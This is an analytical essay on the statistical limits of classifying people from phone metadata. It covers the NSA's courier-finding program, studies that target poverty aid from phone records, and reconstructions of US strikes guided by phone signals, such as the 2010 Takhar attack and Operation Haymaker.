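GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had similar trouble. Its *HIMR Data Mining Research Problem Book* (2011), leaked by Snowden, set out open problems for mathematicians at the Heilbronn Institute, a research centre that works with the agency. In *Data Mining Research Problem Book, Working Thread*, emptywheel points out that NSA research divisions were at the top of the book's distribution list. Nine months before the NSA's courier presentation, GCHQ's researchers wrote that learning from labelled examples had had "surprisingly little impact" at the agency, which they blamed mainly on the difficulty of creating training sets.

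One of GCHQ's problems was how to learn when only some members of one class have labels. It had lists of some payphones, for example, but no labels for any other numbers. Computer scientists call this positive-unlabelled learning. The courier search has the same structure, with a handful of presumed couriers and millions of unlabelled phones.

The unlabelled phones may include those of undiscovered couriers, whom the program would learn to treat as innocent, but there would be very few. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would contain an average of 0.2 couriers' phones. If 1,000 did, the sample would contain about two, and one of the eight "false alarms" might have been a real courier.

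The choice of labelled examples matters more. Suppose first that the known couriers are a random sample of all couriers. Then, for a phone with features x:

P(labelled as a courier | x) = c × P(courier | x)

Here c is the share of all couriers that the agency has identified. Since c is the same for every phone, ranking phones by the left-hand side gives the same order as ranking them by the right-hand side. A program can therefore learn a correct ranking without any examples of phones confirmed to belong to innocent people. Turning the ranking into probabilities requires knowing c, which amounts to knowing how many couriers there are.

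Known couriers are very unlikely to be a random sample. An agency knows about couriers who were named by an informant, called a monitored number or were careless. If most of its informants live in Peshawar, the known couriers will tend to pass through Peshawar, and a program trained on them will learn that passing through Peshawar is suspicious. It learns what got couriers noticed, which may be quite different from what couriers have in common. GCHQ's researchers noted that analysts often needed the content of communications to label a case, but had content for only a small and non-random fraction of the people in the metadata. They asked whether anyone could build valid models from such labels.

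Researchers outside the agencies are still working on how to evaluate such programs. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) compares ways of choosing between versions of a program, including substitute measures for developers who have no confirmed negatives. Most of the results were within a few points of those obtained with the true labels, but one method's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives found, fell from about 91 to about 84 under one substitute. The test conditions were also easy, since the published scores imply that around four in ten test examples were positive, compared with about two in a million if there are 100 couriers among 55 million phones.

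The NSA's extra training data also had unreliable labels, because an intelligence report that mentions a courier may well also contain the number of the courier's landlord. GCHQ calls these "weak labels". Some programs work well despite them if the mistakes are random, but the NSA's filter for "interesting" travel would have kept a well-travelled landlord in the training set and dropped a courier who took dull journeys.

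The NSA checked the final list by counting tasked phones, a measure that also depended on past suspicion. A random 500 phones would be expected to include 0.64 tasked ones, which implies about 70,000 tasked selectors among the 55 million, far more than any plausible number of couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The tasked group is therefore much broader than couriers, and it also leaves out every courier the agency has yet to discover. So the number of couriers in the top 500 could be lower or higher than the 21 tasked phones found there.

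The check would become less informative with use. If analysts task the phones the program ranks highly, more tasked phones will appear near the top in the next test, even if none of them belongs to a courier.

### Why some innocent people are flagged more than others

A false alarm rate is an average over everyone, and some people are much more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Most people in Pakistan don't travel between cities every week, so a program designed to find couriers is unlikely to flag them. Almost all of the 4,400 false alarms might come from, say, 440,000 people who travel often for work. Their false alarm rate would then be about 1 percent, or 125 times the published average.

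The features suggest which innocent people are likely to be flagged. Connecting to many cell towers makes a phone look more like a courier's, so lorry drivers and travelling traders are more likely to be flagged. A trader may also use a different SIM in each town because calls are cheaper that way. An aid worker travels to areas with fighting, switches the phone off on dangerous roads and meets local commanders to negotiate access. Journalists such as Ahmad Zaidan do much the same.

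Gaps in the data can also make someone look suspicious. GCHQ's researchers warned that a count of zero may only mean that the agency failed to collect the records. A phone that apparently never makes calls could belong to someone who makes many calls on a network the agency covers poorly.

Running the program again doesn't fix these errors. The driver will be driving the same route next month, so he will get a high score again for the same reason. An analyst may well take the second score as confirmation. It would be strong evidence if false alarms were random, because few innocent people would then be flagged twice.

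People also change their behaviour when they learn what attracts attention. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) argues that terrorists could defeat a search for unusual behaviour by acting as normally as possible. Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, replied in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), that evasion can itself give people away. In operations against the IRA, British forces running a roadblock would often watch the side roads to see who turned off. In a similar example from GCHQ, some targets bought phones that they used only to call one another, believing this to be safe, and the isolated cluster stood out in the data.

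Taipale is right about this as long as mostly guilty people take evasive action. But where people believe that drones find their targets through phones, innocent people also have a good reason to leave theirs at home or turn them off when they visit a relative whose friends might be targets. Couriers, meanwhile, may have stopped carrying phones altogether. The same feature then catches more innocent people and fewer couriers, and a false alarm rate measured in 2012 no longer applies. GCHQ's researchers expected such "concept drift" and concluded that any algorithm would need periodic retraining. To retrain an algorithm that detects couriers, the NSA, which started with seven confirmed examples, would need new ones.

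### A lead or a target

Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, wanted governments to stop searching for terrorists by pattern. They argued that companies that detect credit card fraud can learn from thousands of known cases a year, while major terrorist attacks are rare and each one is different. They preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government knew that two future hijackers were linked to al-Qaeda. The two men lived together in San Diego, and one was listed in the phone book. The office of the US director of national intelligence (ODNI) has said that its counterterrorism analysts often work this way, starting from a known or suspected terrorist.

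Taipale answered that attacks may be rare but the activities leading up to them are more common, so investigators can look for patterns in money transfers, false identities or recruitment. Couriers also repeat an activity, carrying messages, and the NSA's test supports Taipale in their case, because a random forest trained on a handful of couriers did far better than chance at finding the one left out of the training data.

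They disagree most sharply over how to judge such a result. Shortly after the 2001 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched American records for people with characteristics that he thought might indicate terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a false positive rate above 99 percent, meaning that over 99 percent of the people on the list were innocent. The false alarm rate as defined here was about 0.0004 percent, or 1,195 innocent people out of some 300 million.

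Taipale would judge the list by its "lift", meaning how much more common the wanted people are on it than in the general population. Nineteen hijackers among 300 million people is about one in 16 million, and five on a list of 1,200 is one in 240, so the lift is around 66,000. Jonas and Harper reasonably object to this example because Asher built his profile after the attacks, when everyone knew who the hijackers were. But even a list with high lift, one vastly better than picking names at random, can have low precision and consist almost entirely of innocent people.

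Whether flagging thousands of innocent people is acceptable depends on what happens to them. Of the 4,450 phones the retrained program flags, 50 belong to couriers. If an analyst spends an hour on each phone, a team of ten needs about 11 weeks to check them all. An agency hunting bin Laden would surely consider that worth the time. If drones attacked everyone on the list, they would kill 88 other people for every courier, even before counting bystanders.

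Schneier, in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, endorses the academic Floyd Rudmin's conclusion that NSA mass surveillance is "useless for finding terrorists". That is too strong as a general claim, because the next check on each lead might take little work. *Case study A8/2*, a British account of GCHQ's use of bulk data, describes a search for patterns of behaviour that suggested attack planning, which found an email address in contact with someone in Britain. GCHQ read the emails, discovered details of a plot and other members of the network, and arrests followed. This is a success story, reported without a count of the searches that led nowhere, but it shows that a search for patterns can produce a useful lead.

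Still, GCHQ's researchers set a much higher standard than 1 percent precision. They wrote that an analyst might have time to follow up three leads if one was probably of interest, but that a list of three hundred with five of interest, a precision of 1.7 percent, was "not much use". By that standard, the NSA's list would need further sorting before it was worth an analyst's time.

Taipale proposed doing this sorting in stages. He accepted that a single test for something very rare, even a highly accurate one, produces mostly false positives. In his design, a broad first screen passes a smaller group to a more careful and expensive one, and investigators follow links from confirmed cases to find people the first screen missed. He cited research on model systems in which this greatly reduced false positives, but acknowledged that real systems needed more study.

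A second check can greatly raise precision, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it clears 99 percent of the innocent people on the NSA's list and keeps 80 percent of the couriers. That leaves 44 innocent people and 40 couriers, so precision rises from 1 percent to 48 percent. If the second check also relies on travel and phone habits, it might clear only half of the innocent people. Then 2,200 of them remain alongside the 40 couriers, and precision is still below 2 percent. GCHQ's researchers listed a version of this as an unsolved problem. They noted that scores based on a person's contacts, timing and movements aren't independent, so an analyst can't simply multiply them together.

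Even after a successful second stage, about half the people on the list would be innocent. Taipale wanted governments to use these tools only to decide whom to investigate, never to prove guilt or automatically trigger serious consequences. Jim Treinen, a security researcher interviewed by SC Magazine, expected that the NSA used its program in an advisory role, with human analysts making the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

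What happens to the driver whose number ends in 417 depends largely on what those analysts look at. Another month of his phone records will show the same trips between the same two towns, but if they call the firm whose goods he carries, they could learn why he makes them.

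## What open research can infer from phone records

Outsiders cannot repeat the NSA's courier test because the phone records and the list of couriers are secret. But development economists have built similar programs to find poor people. They call this work "targeting" because its purpose is to decide who should receive aid. Unlike the NSA, they can check a program's predictions by sending someone to the person's home.

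### Finding the poorest households

*Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015) used the records of 1.5 million subscribers to Rwanda's largest network. The researchers phoned a random sample of 856, asked about housing and possessions, and combined the answers into a wealth index. Their software generated several thousand features from each person's records and discarded those that didn't help to predict wealth. For people left out of training, predicted and actual wealth had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so more than half of the variation in wealth was unexplained.

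Averages for whole districts were much more accurate than estimates for individual subscribers. They had a correlation of 0.92 with a government survey of 12,792 households, partly because overestimates for some subscribers cancelled out underestimates for others. This averaging helps an aid agency choose between districts but does not make the estimate for any single subscriber more accurate.

Researchers often measure how well a program picks out individuals using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen person who isn't poor, so random guessing scores 0.5. In Rwanda the AUC was 0.81 for the poorest quarter and 0.72 for the poorest twentieth, though the second figure is based on only about 43 people.

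In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) studied the harder problem of identifying "ultra-poor" households for an aid programme in 80 of the poorest villages of Balkh province, Afghanistan. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped fund the study. Villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth, and government and charity staff then checked the households they had nominated. A household qualified if it met at least three of six criteria, such as having no adult man with an income or school-age children who worked for pay. With the households' consent, the researchers matched 535 of them to six months of phone records and computed 797 features for each.

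Of the 535 households, 146 (27 percent) were ultra-poor. The program also flagged 146 households, and 42 percent of those were ultra-poor. It found about 61 ultra-poor households, missed 85 and wrongly flagged 85 others, for a miss rate of 58 percent and a false alarm rate of about 22 percent. A random pick would have been right 27 percent of the time. The usual survey measures weren't much better than the phone data, with 49 percent for a list of possessions and 45 percent for household spending.

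Even the 42 percent precision depends on the sample, which deliberately included extra ultra-poor households. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that about 5 percent of the households whose phones they could match were ultra-poor. At the same error rates, precision would fall to about 9 percent, because of the base-rate problem that also affects the courier search.

During the pandemic, Togo's government used such a program to decide who would receive emergency cash. It wanted to reach the poorest people in the country's 100 poorest cantons, the smallest administrative units, and had funds for 29 percent of those who registered. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, trained the program on a phone survey of 8,915 subscribers. They couldn't measure spending over the phone, so they estimated it from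 twelve facts about each household, which capture only about half of the variation in spending. The program missed 53 percent of the poorest people, while the other methods available to the government would have missed between 59 and 78 percent.

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent field trial, which took place in Bangladesh and used records from all four phone companies in the area. Its results were the weakest of the three. In each of these tests, the program flagged as many people as were actually poor, so precision also equals the share of poor people it found.

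| Test | Sample | How researchers decided who was poor | Precision of a random pick | Precision of the program | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 80 poor villages | 535 households | Neighbours' ranking and a visit | 27% | 42% | 0.68 |
| Togo, 100 poorest cantons | 8,915 people | Estimate from twelve household facts | 30% | 47% | 0.70 |
| Togo, nationwide simulation | 4,171 households | Measured spending | 29% | 50% | 0.73 |
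| Bangladesh, part of one district | 5,006 households | Measured spending | 21% | 32% | 0.61 |

In Bangladesh, a conventional survey of 45 facts about each household, such as its size and the material of its roof, reached 52 percent. Phone data is attractive mainly because screening one more household costs almost nothing, while the survey cost $1.25 per household.

Much of what the program learned in Togo was where poor people live. In the nationwide test, its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with actual spending, compared with 0.42 for a version that used only location features. A program trained to find couriers would also rely on location if most of its known couriers passed through Peshawar.

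### Accuracy across groups, countries and years

Phone records are much better for distinguishing a rich city-dweller from a poor farmer than for distinguishing two farmers by wealth. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis in four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.59 in a nationwide sample from Togo, 0.44 in one from Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in five Malawian cities, and only 0.20 in rural Balkh, where nearly everyone is poor. Among rural people in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.37.

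The NSA's first random forest missed half the couriers and had a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent. At a similar miss rate, the model in the Afghan study had a false alarm rate of 22 percent, more than a hundred times higher. Couriers may use their phones more distinctively than poor people do, but the NSA's test was also easier. It compared couriers with random Pakistani phone users, while the Afghan study compared very poor households with neighbours who were only slightly better off. An equally hard test would have compared couriers with lorry drivers and travelling traders.

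The four-country study also shows that such programs need many labelled examples. Accuracy improved quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed and was still rising after 4,000. The NSA, by comparison, had seven confirmed couriers. Some facts about people hardly show up in phone records. Predictions of income were no better than guesses in any country where the researchers tried them, and the correlation for mental health was never above 0.23.

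A model trained in one country can be almost useless in another. In *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data*, Blumenstock trained one model on the Rwandan sample and another on 1,234 male heads of household in two Afghan provinces. The Rwandan model explained 33 percent of the variation in wealth in Rwanda, and the Afghan model did about as well in Afghanistan. When each was applied to the other country's data, they explained 5 and 7 percent. He suggests that local phone habits may be one reason. In many countries, people ask for a call back by ringing and hanging up before the other person, who is usually richer, answers. Where this is common, a phone with many incoming calls and many calls of zero duration, both patterns that drew the attention of SKYNET's analysts, may belong to someone who is saving money.

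Programs also go out of date. In Togo, using a model or phone records about 18 months old reduced precision by 10 to 14 percent, which removed most of the advantage over paying everyone in the poorest areas. A fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network the year before, so a program using the older records could not have scored them.

*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) followed the same 505 people in Haiti from 2018 to 2021. Predictions from a model trained on the first survey had a correlation of 0.44 with wealth at the time and 0.37 with wealth in the second survey. The researchers attribute the decline to the pandemic, changes in who was rich and who was poor, and the spread of apps such as WhatsApp, which carry conversations that call records miss. But a new model trained on the later data did worse, at 0.32, so the first model's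 age can't be the whole explanation. The first model also had an advantage because it was tested on the same people it was trained on, so the decline could be steeper for other people.

Nearly all of these studies come from Blumenstock and his collaborators, and the Haitian study uses their methods. Similar results from researchers with no connection to the group would be reassuring.

### Unique records, uncertain users

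Phone records are much better for singling people out than for sorting them into categories. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of location data on 1.5 million people and found that four points, each an hour and a cell tower, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Removing names and numbers therefore gives limited protection, because someone who knows four places a person has been, and when, can usually find that person's record and read the rest of it.

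A list of calls can also reveal private facts. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell at Stanford University collected call and text metadata from more than 800 volunteers for *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016). One volunteer had spoken to a cardiologist, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device, which strongly suggested a heart condition. This kind of inference works because the numbers belong to organisations with a known purpose. It doesn't require a classifier, and it is little evidence of how well one would work when the contacts are private individuals.

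Metadata can be very intrusive and still be a poor basis for classifying people. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues that machine learning performs poorly at classifying people for mass surveillance, and that restricting it to metadata doesn't solve the privacy problem.

A unique record identifies a pattern of phone use, but that pattern may belong to more than one person. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues report that phone sharing is common and that phones with several SIMs are very common. They don't measure how often people share, but their ownership figures give a rough idea of how many people could. 65 percent of adults owned a phone and 85 percent lived in a household that had one, so about a fifth of adults had no phone but could borrow a relative's. In rural areas, 71 percent of men but only 33 percent of women owned a phone, so a husband's record may well include his wife's calls.

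There were also many more active numbers than owners. In the second quarter of 2019, people called or texted from 4.89 million Togolese numbers. Between 2.4 and 2.9 million adults owned phones, depending on the population estimate, so there were 1.7 to 2 active numbers for each of them. Some of these numbers would have belonged to businesses, visitors or teenagers, and others to people who changed SIMs during the quarter. A person with two SIMs has two partial records, and either may contain too little for a program to classify them correctly. Some SIMs have no history. Of the SIMs people used to register for the cash programme in late 2020, 27 percent had made no outgoing call or text between March and September.

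Location is uncertain too, especially when a program has to work out where someone lives. The Togolese researchers inferred each subscriber's home from the towers the phone used and asked people where they lived. The inferred prefecture, one of 40, matched the reported one for only 70 percent of people. The results were substantially worse for the 397 cantons, although some people were unsure which canton they lived in. A courier search that counts nights away from home would miscount those nights whenever it got the home wrong.

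### From poverty to militancy

Membership of an armed group is harder to study than poverty, which is common and can be measured with surveys, because members are rare and have good reason to lie. The open studies also had hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, recent data and, in most cases, people's consent. Their results are therefore probably a rough upper limit on how well a program could tell militants from people who live and travel in similar ways. This is an inference, since none of these studies looked for militants. It could be wrong if militants' security precautions leave unusually clear traces, as might happen when members of a group all change their SIMs on the same day.

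Even poverty is hard to define. In the Afghan villages, the correlation between a household's possessions and its spending was only 0.37, and fewer than half of the ultra-poor households in the phone sample were among its poorest 27 percent by either measure. A program can look inaccurate because it was trained on one definition and tested against another. The definition of "militant" is far more disputed. It might include a fighter, a cook, a man who pays a tax to the local commander or, judging by the NSA's label for Ahmad Zaidan, a reporter who interviews the leaders. When an agency's labels mix these people together, a high score could indicate any of them.

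Phone-based methods also can't assess people who have no phone. When the Afghan researchers assumed that households with no phone would get no aid, their method was barely better than choosing at random. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such systems can miss the most marginalised people. Searching phone records for militants likewise misses those who have given up their phones.

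Agencies say they don't rely on phone data alone, and the open studies have tested whether a second source helps. In Afghanistan, combining the phone program with the two survey measures raised the AUC to 0.78, from 0.73 for the best of the three alone. The three made the same mistakes only slightly more often than chance would predict. In Bangladesh, adding phone data to the survey generally brought no improvement. An agency therefore can't assume that a combined score is more accurate, even with an independent source, until it has tested the score on people whose status it knows.

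## Records of US strikes guided by phone signals

People can sometimes find out who died in an airstrike, which provides a rough test of the intelligence behind it. Journalists and researchers have done this for some American strikes, and leaked military documents contain totals for others. In most of these records, the Americans used phone signals to find someone they already wanted to kill.

### From a SIM card to a man on a screen

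GILGAMESH was the NSA's code name for the fake cell towers mounted on drones flown for the military's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC). The Intercept reported in 2014 that a target's phone connected to one without its owner noticing. *Finding People's Locations Based on Their Activities in Cyberspace* quotes an NSA document that calls this "PREDATOR-based active geolocation" and mentions a new algorithm for it. The algorithm presumably combines readings from different points on the drone's circular path.

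The result is accurate to within 30 feet, which is much more precise than tower records. But a circle of that radius still covers about 260 square metres, enough for a family's house or a crowded tea shop, so the crew has to work out which person on the video has the phone.

The Intercept's *Firing Blind* describes one way, set out in a British intelligence document, to check who is carrying a phone. The crew watches a building, follows anyone who leaves, and checks whether the phone signal moves with them. Clothing and gait then help the crew recognise the person again. This is a good test of who has the phone, but it doesn't reveal the person's name.

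The CIA used a similar NSA platform, SHENANIGANS, which collected data from wireless routers and computers as well as phones. In 2012 its operators flew 43 missions over Yemen in six months and, according to one of them, mapped the "Wi-Fi fingerprint" of nearly every major town.

### The drone operator's account

The most detailed inside account of these strikes comes from the former drone operator who spoke anonymously to The Intercept in 2014. He had served on a JSOC task force that hunted "high value" targets and had also worked with the NSA. "It's really like we're targeting a cell phone," he said. He said the NSA's geolocation unit sometimes helped with a strike without knowing whether the intended person had the phone.

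A phone could become separated from its supposed owner in several ways. Some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards. Others didn't know that anyone was tracking them and lent their phones to friends, spouses or children. Some Taliban leaders collected everyone's SIM cards in a bag at meetings, mixed them up and handed them out again. If the cards are returned at random, on average only one person gets his own back, however many attend. A strike based on a shuffled card would usually still hit a Taliban member, but one based on a borrowed phone could hit the target's child.

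The operator estimated that signals intelligence triggered "almost 90 percent" of the operations he worked on in Afghanistan. He said the two sources of intelligence required for a strike often both relied on NSA data. In Yemen, where JSOC had almost no informants, the two sources were the phone signal and the drone's video. These are poor checks on each other for confirming a target's identity, because the crew finds the man on the video by going to where the phone is, so the two sources will agree even if he has borrowed the phone.

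He also thought the approval process encouraged risky strikes. Getting from the first intelligence to a strike in Yemen could take 18 months or more. Commanders with a 60-day authorisation might therefore shoot even when civilians were likely to die, for fear of never getting another chance.

The account comes from a single anonymous source, but he took part in the strikes and the Snowden documents independently confirm the tracking technology, so it is good evidence that JSOC used phone signals to target people. He also credited the technology with killing terrorists and breaking up networks that planted roadside bombs, which makes him sound less like someone with a grudge.

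His figure of 90 percent is weaker evidence because it is his own estimate, based on mission reports that outsiders can't read, and it covers only the operations he worked on. He said strikes had "absolutely" killed innocent people, but he named no case that anyone could investigate. His claim that mistakes were more likely in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan is a sensible inference from the shortage of informants there, but he didn't base it on a count of errors.

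The Intercept cited Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone sensor operator who gave his name, in support of the account. Bryant confirmed that targets kept changing phones and SIM cards, but he said drone crews had little idea where their intelligence came from and that he had "no clue" about the NSA's involvement. The most important claim, about the NSA's role, therefore still rests on one witness.

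Caitlin Hayden, a spokesperson for the National Security Council, replied that the government's assessments did not rest on "a single piece of information". She would not say whether strikes ever went ahead without human intelligence. Her answer is compatible with the operator's account, since a strike based on a phone signal and a video feed would rest on two pieces of information.

The operator said that in May 2013 President Obama had cleared 16 people in Yemen and five in Somalia for strikes. A list of 21 individuals is very different from SKYNET's ranking of millions of phones, but the operator described only how JSOC tracked people, so the account doesn't rule out that a similar ranking was used to find them in the first place.

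### How the Takhar attack hit the wrong man

On 2 September 2010, aircraft attacked a car in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan, and killed ten people. The American military believed it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. In *The Takhar attack* (2011), Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, concluded that the man it had identified as Amin was someone else. She interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, Afghan officials and senior officers from the special forces unit that carried out the attack.

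The unit's own account, in passages of her report that emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes, makes it possible to follow the reasoning:

1. A detainee in American custody gave information that led the unit to identify a relative of his, Muhammad Amin, as the shadow deputy governor.
2. Analysts monitored mobile phones and mapped a group connected to the Taliban and the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an allied militant group.
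3. They found that Amin had been calling a number in Kabul.
4. They came to believe that someone had passed the SIM card for that number to Amin, and that he now called himself Zabet Amanullah.
5. They tracked the phone, and aircraft attacked the car it was in.

The US wrongly believed that Amin had taken over the SIM card. Zabet Amanullah was a real person using his own phone. He was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001, and he was in Takhar to help his nephew run for parliament.

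This case involved contact chaining, and no classifier is known to have been used. The chaining correctly showed that Amin and Amanullah were in contact by phone, but the analysts then treated them as one man.

The analysts' theory wasn't absurd, because insurgents did swap SIM cards and use false names, but it was very hard to disprove from phone data. A phone user calling himself Zabet Amanullah is normally good evidence that he is Zabet Amanullah. Once the analysts had decided the name was an alias, they took it as further evidence of deception. Months of careful tracking couldn't correct the error either, since the phone would be wherever Amanullah was, whichever name they gave him.

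According to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, Amanullah lived openly in Kabul, where he was studying English and computing and had a stake in a pharmacy. Stamps in his passport showed he was in India for medical treatment when the Americans thought their target was running operations in northern Afghanistan. Clark argued that they could have discovered their mistake by talking to local people or watching election coverage on national television. The special forces unit told her it was "targeting the telephones" rather than tracking a name.

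The NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ISAF, defended the attack from the beginning. ISAF Joint Command's *Coalition forces conduct precision strike against senior IMU member in Takhar province* (2010), published the same day, reported that the strike had killed or injured eight to 12 insurgents after "careful planning to ensure no civilians were present". No ground force could go to the scene immediately.

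An assessment team from ISAF and two Afghan ministries then investigated the reports of civilian deaths. The team's leader, the Italian general Luigi Scollo, said in ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) that the team was "very confident" that Amin had been in the car and was dead. The team couldn't rule out civilian casualties, but it had watched the aircraft's video and seen no campaign material on the outside of the vehicle. Scollo asked why an election official or candidate had been travelling with "a known terrorist".

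After Clark's report came out, NATO spokesman John Dorrian said in NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011) that multiple sources had confirmed the target's identity and that the military had tracked him for nearly six months. The military called its proof iron-clad but said publishing it would put sensitive intelligence methods at risk.

Clark's case is far stronger on the public evidence. Michael Semple, a Taliban specialist at Harvard, said he had interviewed Amin in Pakistan about six months after the attack. Amin told Semple that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the attack, and that Amanullah had talked about the election. *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011) quotes the Afghanistan Analysts Network's reply to ISAF, which adds that Clark compared the special forces' information about Amin with Amin's own account of his life and with two independent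 sources.

The military may have had several sources, but if they all started from the same phone, they would all have repeated the same mistake. Dorrian said that intelligence gathered after the strike had also confirmed Amin's death. Amin said that he saw his name in the news, realised the attack had been meant for him, and didn't discuss it with anyone. Analysts might have mistaken his silence for confirmation of his death.

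Scollo called the information behind the strike "extremely accurate", which was probably true of the phone's location. The aircraft hit only one car in a convoy of six. ISAF's statements refer to an "air weapons team", which usually means attack helicopters, so drones may not have fired. Using a different aircraft would not have corrected the mistake about the SIM card, which had already been made.

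Nine men besides Amanullah died. Extracts from Clark's report in a Dutch blog post, *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011), describe all nine as civilians who were working on the campaign. ISAF and the special forces unit still regarded their deaths as legally justified. Clark asked whether the military now treated people as combatants merely because they were close to someone on its kill-or-capture list. According to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, that list had 744 names in September 2010.

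### Thin data in Yemen and Somalia

The military relied on phones even more in Yemen and Somalia, where it had few troops or informants, than in Afghanistan, where it had many of both. The leaked Pentagon study of JSOC's operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 found that signals intelligence, much of it from foreign governments, made up more than half of the intelligence on targets. The rest came mostly from human sources run by the CIA. The study called these sources "neither as timely nor as focused" as what troops learn by questioning prisoners and searching captured material.

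The military also had very little phone data in Somalia and Yemen. The Intercept reports that it received 8,900 cell data reports a month in Afghanistan, 160 in Somalia and 50 in Yemen. With so few reports, an analyst is less likely to notice when a phone's movements or contacts don't fit its supposed owner.

Distance also made video checks harder. In Iraq, more than 80 percent of the final operations against targets took place within 150 kilometres of an air base. Most targets in Yemen were about 500 kilometres from the American base in Djibouti, and some in Somalia were more than 1,000 kilometres from it. Aircraft could spend half their flying time in transit, which left gaps in coverage that the study called "blinks". If a crew stops watching a man for two hours, it may have to use his phone to find him again, and someone else may have the phone by then.

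Strikes made up 75 percent of the operations in the region, and the study criticized them for destroying intelligence. Usually nobody was on the ground to collect the dead man's phone or question the people who knew him. The study treated this mainly as a loss of new leads, but the attackers also lose their best chance of discovering that they have killed the wrong man.

The study is useful because it was an internal assessment, but the people who circulated it had their own interests. In 2013 the Obama administration was considering moving most of the drone programme from the CIA to the Pentagon, and the military wanted more bases, drones and eavesdropping equipment. A study that emphasised shortages would help the military get them. The study also contains little about killing the wrong people, and no estimate of how often it happened.

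Michael Flynn, an officer who co-wrote the 2008 account of the targeting cycle, later ran the Defense Intelligence Agency. He told The Intercept that the military relied far too much on signals intelligence, which he considered easy to fool. He said human sources had to confirm that the person was there, because "what you really intercepted was the phone".

But human sources can be wrong or lie. In 2011 American officials said they had killed a local governor in Yemen because Yemeni officials hadn't told them he was at a gathering of al-Qaeda figures. "We think we got played," one of them said, though Yemen's government disputed the story. In Afghanistan's Kunar province, a business rival falsely accused a timber trader, Haji Matin, of being a militant. American forces bombed his home and killed several of his relatives, and he then became an insurgent leader.

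When a strike kills civilians, outsiders often can't tell which kind of intelligence failed. In December 2009 the first strike in Yemen that Obama is known to have authorised killed 14 women and 21 children at al-Majala. The White House has never publicly explained what went wrong, and The Intercept could not establish whether phone metadata played a part.

### Who died in Operation Haymaker

Operation Haymaker was an American campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in the mountains of north-eastern Afghanistan. According to slides that an intelligence source gave to The Intercept, airstrikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013 and produced no more than 35 jackpots, or hits on the intended person. The source said that drones carried out about nine in ten such airstrikes.

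One table compares airstrikes with ground raids over five months in 2012:

| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| People captured | 61 | not given |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| Jackpots per mission | 48% | 70% |

The military's success rate, in the last row, divides jackpots by missions, and airstrikes did better on that measure. Dividing jackpots by deaths gives a very different result, because an average airstrike killed nearly six people and only about one in eight of the dead was the target. The Intercept cautions that the slide doesn't make clear whether the 155 deaths include the jackpots. If they don't, the targets' share of the dead was slightly lower.

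"Not the intended target" covers everyone killed other than the target, whether militant or civilian. If a missile killed a Taliban commander at dinner along with his deputy, his bodyguard, his cousin and a neighbour, the other four would all be counted this way. The slides therefore don't support the common claim that nearly nine out of ten victims were civilians.

The military's label for the dead also doesn't show how many were civilians. The slides list them as "enemy killed in action", but the source said that troops applied this label to unidentified men of military age unless there was evidence that they weren't combatants. Of the at least 136 people killed who weren't targets, anywhere from none to all could in principle have been civilians. Both extremes are unlikely, but the slides don't contain the information needed to narrow the range.

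The raids also caught mostly people other than the target. Of the 61 people captured, 48 were not jackpots, but the raiders could question them and let them go.

Research by Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, is better evidence about civilians. He found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. That surprised many people, since a drone can watch a target for hours before it fires. Lewis blamed the camera's narrow view, which he called the "soda straw effect", and how the work was split among teams around the world. Drones and crewed aircraft may also have attacked different kinds of targets, so the use of drones may not explain the whole gap.

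Phone signals were one of several intelligence sources in Haymaker. In Waygal district, where the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had many informants, a third of the active targets had phones the Americans could track. Missiles killed several people at a time even where intelligence was plentiful, so relying on phones can't be the only reason for the high death toll.

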